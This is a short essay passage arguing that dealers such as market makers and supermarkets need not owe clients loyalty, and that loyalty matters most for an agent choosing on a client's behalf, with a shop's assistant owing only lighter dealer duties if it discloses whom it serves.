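People trade with dealers every day without needing their loyalty. The woman who sold her shares at 10:00 could compare the market maker's bid with others. She needed the market maker only to honour its quote and obey the rules against abusing what it knew. Supermarkets owe no duty of loyalty either, and their customers can compare milk prices elsewhere. Imposing fiduciary duties on such sellers would add costs and do little for clients. Nasdaq's missing eighths show that many rivals and public quotes don't guarantee low prices, but the remedy there was stronger competition.

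Loyalty matters most for whoever chooses for the client. If a client has one agent that searches widely and takes nothing from sellers, it can bargain with shops that seek only their own profit. A shop's assistant could then owe only a dealer's lighter duties, as long as it makes clear whom it works for and the shop doesn't block its customers' own agents.
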